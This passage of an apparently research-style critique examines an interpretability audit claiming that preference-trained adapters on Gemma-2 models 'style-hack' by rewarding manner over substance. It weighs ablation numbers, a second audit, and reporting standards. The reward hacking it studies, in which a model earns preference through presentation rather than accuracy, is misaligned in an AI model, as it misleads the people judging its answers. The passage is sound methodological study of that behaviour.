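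Masking the style features improved the win rates in both models, but from a very low base. The frozen models score 8.48% and 34.71%, so every adapter made the answers much worse. Masking recovered a quarter of that loss at 2B and about a sixth at 9B. Ferrao and colleagues take this as confirmation that style-hacking causes much of the incoherence. To support that, they would need to train adapters with a random, equally active set of features masked instead. If those adapters recovered as much, the benefit would come from restricting the adapter rather than from removing style.

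### Which conclusions survive

The most literal version of the result holds in both models. Switching off the features that DeepSeek labelled style raises the loss more than switching off those it labelled alignment. The increases are 2.54 for style and 0.05 for alignment at 2B, and 0.75 and 0.21 at 9B.

Missed features also affect comparisons of totals less than comparisons of averages. At 9B, suppose again that the missed style features do nothing and the missed alignment features resemble the caught ones. The alignment total rises only to 0.30, still well below the style total of 0.75. With the other set turned off, the comparison is 1.43 against 1.25, close enough for the missing random sets to matter.

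The claim that an average style feature matters more than an average alignment feature is well supported at 2B, but the size of the gap is not. The ratio ranges from about 3 to about 40, depending on the assumptions. At 9B, the data are compatible with both a fivefold advantage for style and no advantage. The paper's figure of "nearly 6 times greater" is at one end of the range the labels allow.

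The experiment supports no conclusion about honesty specifically in either model, because it never switched off the honesty features on their own. The claim about style also needs qualifying, because the ablation doesn't show whether the adapter used layout, tone or something else in that broad category.

An independent audit suggests that the distinction matters. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the UltraFeedback data with different answers and preference labels, and steered features according to how their activity differed between preferred and rejected answers. For Gemma-2 9B, GPT-5-mini sorted the 50 features most associated with preferred answers, the 50 most associated with rejected answers, and 50 random ones.

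| Category | More active in rejected answers | More active in preferred answers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Wedgwood and colleagues point out that this contrasts with the earlier audit's emphasis on structure. Features for hedging, politeness and asking for clarification dominate, and features for layout are no more common than in the random set. Both studies give some support to the broad idea that preference data reward manner more than subject matter, but they do not both support the narrower idea that the data reward formatting. The later study is weaker evidence than an ablation, because it shows which features differ between answers, not which ones cause an improvement. It also used a much later layer and a retrained autoencoder, and no person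 has systematically checked GPT-5-mini's categories.

Ferrao and colleagues also argue that the agreement between their two models means small models can predict what happens in larger ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks researchers to specify which aspects of a finding should generalize. Trott followed attention heads that look at the previous token through training, in nine random seeds of each of four model sizes. The heads appeared at similar times, but their positions varied much more. In the preference-training audit, the style result has the same direction in the 2B and 9B models, but its size falls from 37 to 5.5 and the effect of retraining on mathematics reverses. The autoencoders also differ in width and in how many features are active at once, so comparing these two models gives only weak support for a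 claim about scale.

The term "style-hacking" adds a further claim about what the features do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To test the second, researchers should predict which outputs will change and which will not. If the adapter wins preference through presentation, switching off its style features should reduce its advantage mainly on pairs of answers that differ in layout or tone, and much less on pairs that differ only in accuracy. Ferrao and colleagues report the average loss over all pairs, which cannot show this difference.

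### What an audit should report

A reader could have settled most of these questions if the paper had included a few more numbers. An audit by concept category should report:

- the full codebook, the labeller's prompt and version, and how the coders settled disagreements (Mai and colleagues had a third expert decide);
- a table of the labeller's categories against the coders', with "other" included and at least two coders who saw more than the explanations;
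- how the auditor drew the checked features, with the number of features in each group;
- the total effect of each set as well as the effect per feature, and how much of the behaviour lies outside all the sets;
- the effect of each set with the others on and with the others off;
- losses to at least four decimals, with their spread over prompts and training runs (in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the feature most strongly linked to failure changed from one random seed to the next);
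- the same ablation on random sets that remove an equal amount of activation, which *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds by adding random features until the size of the removed vector matches;
- the result under the least favourable plausible assumption about missed features, next to the headline figure.
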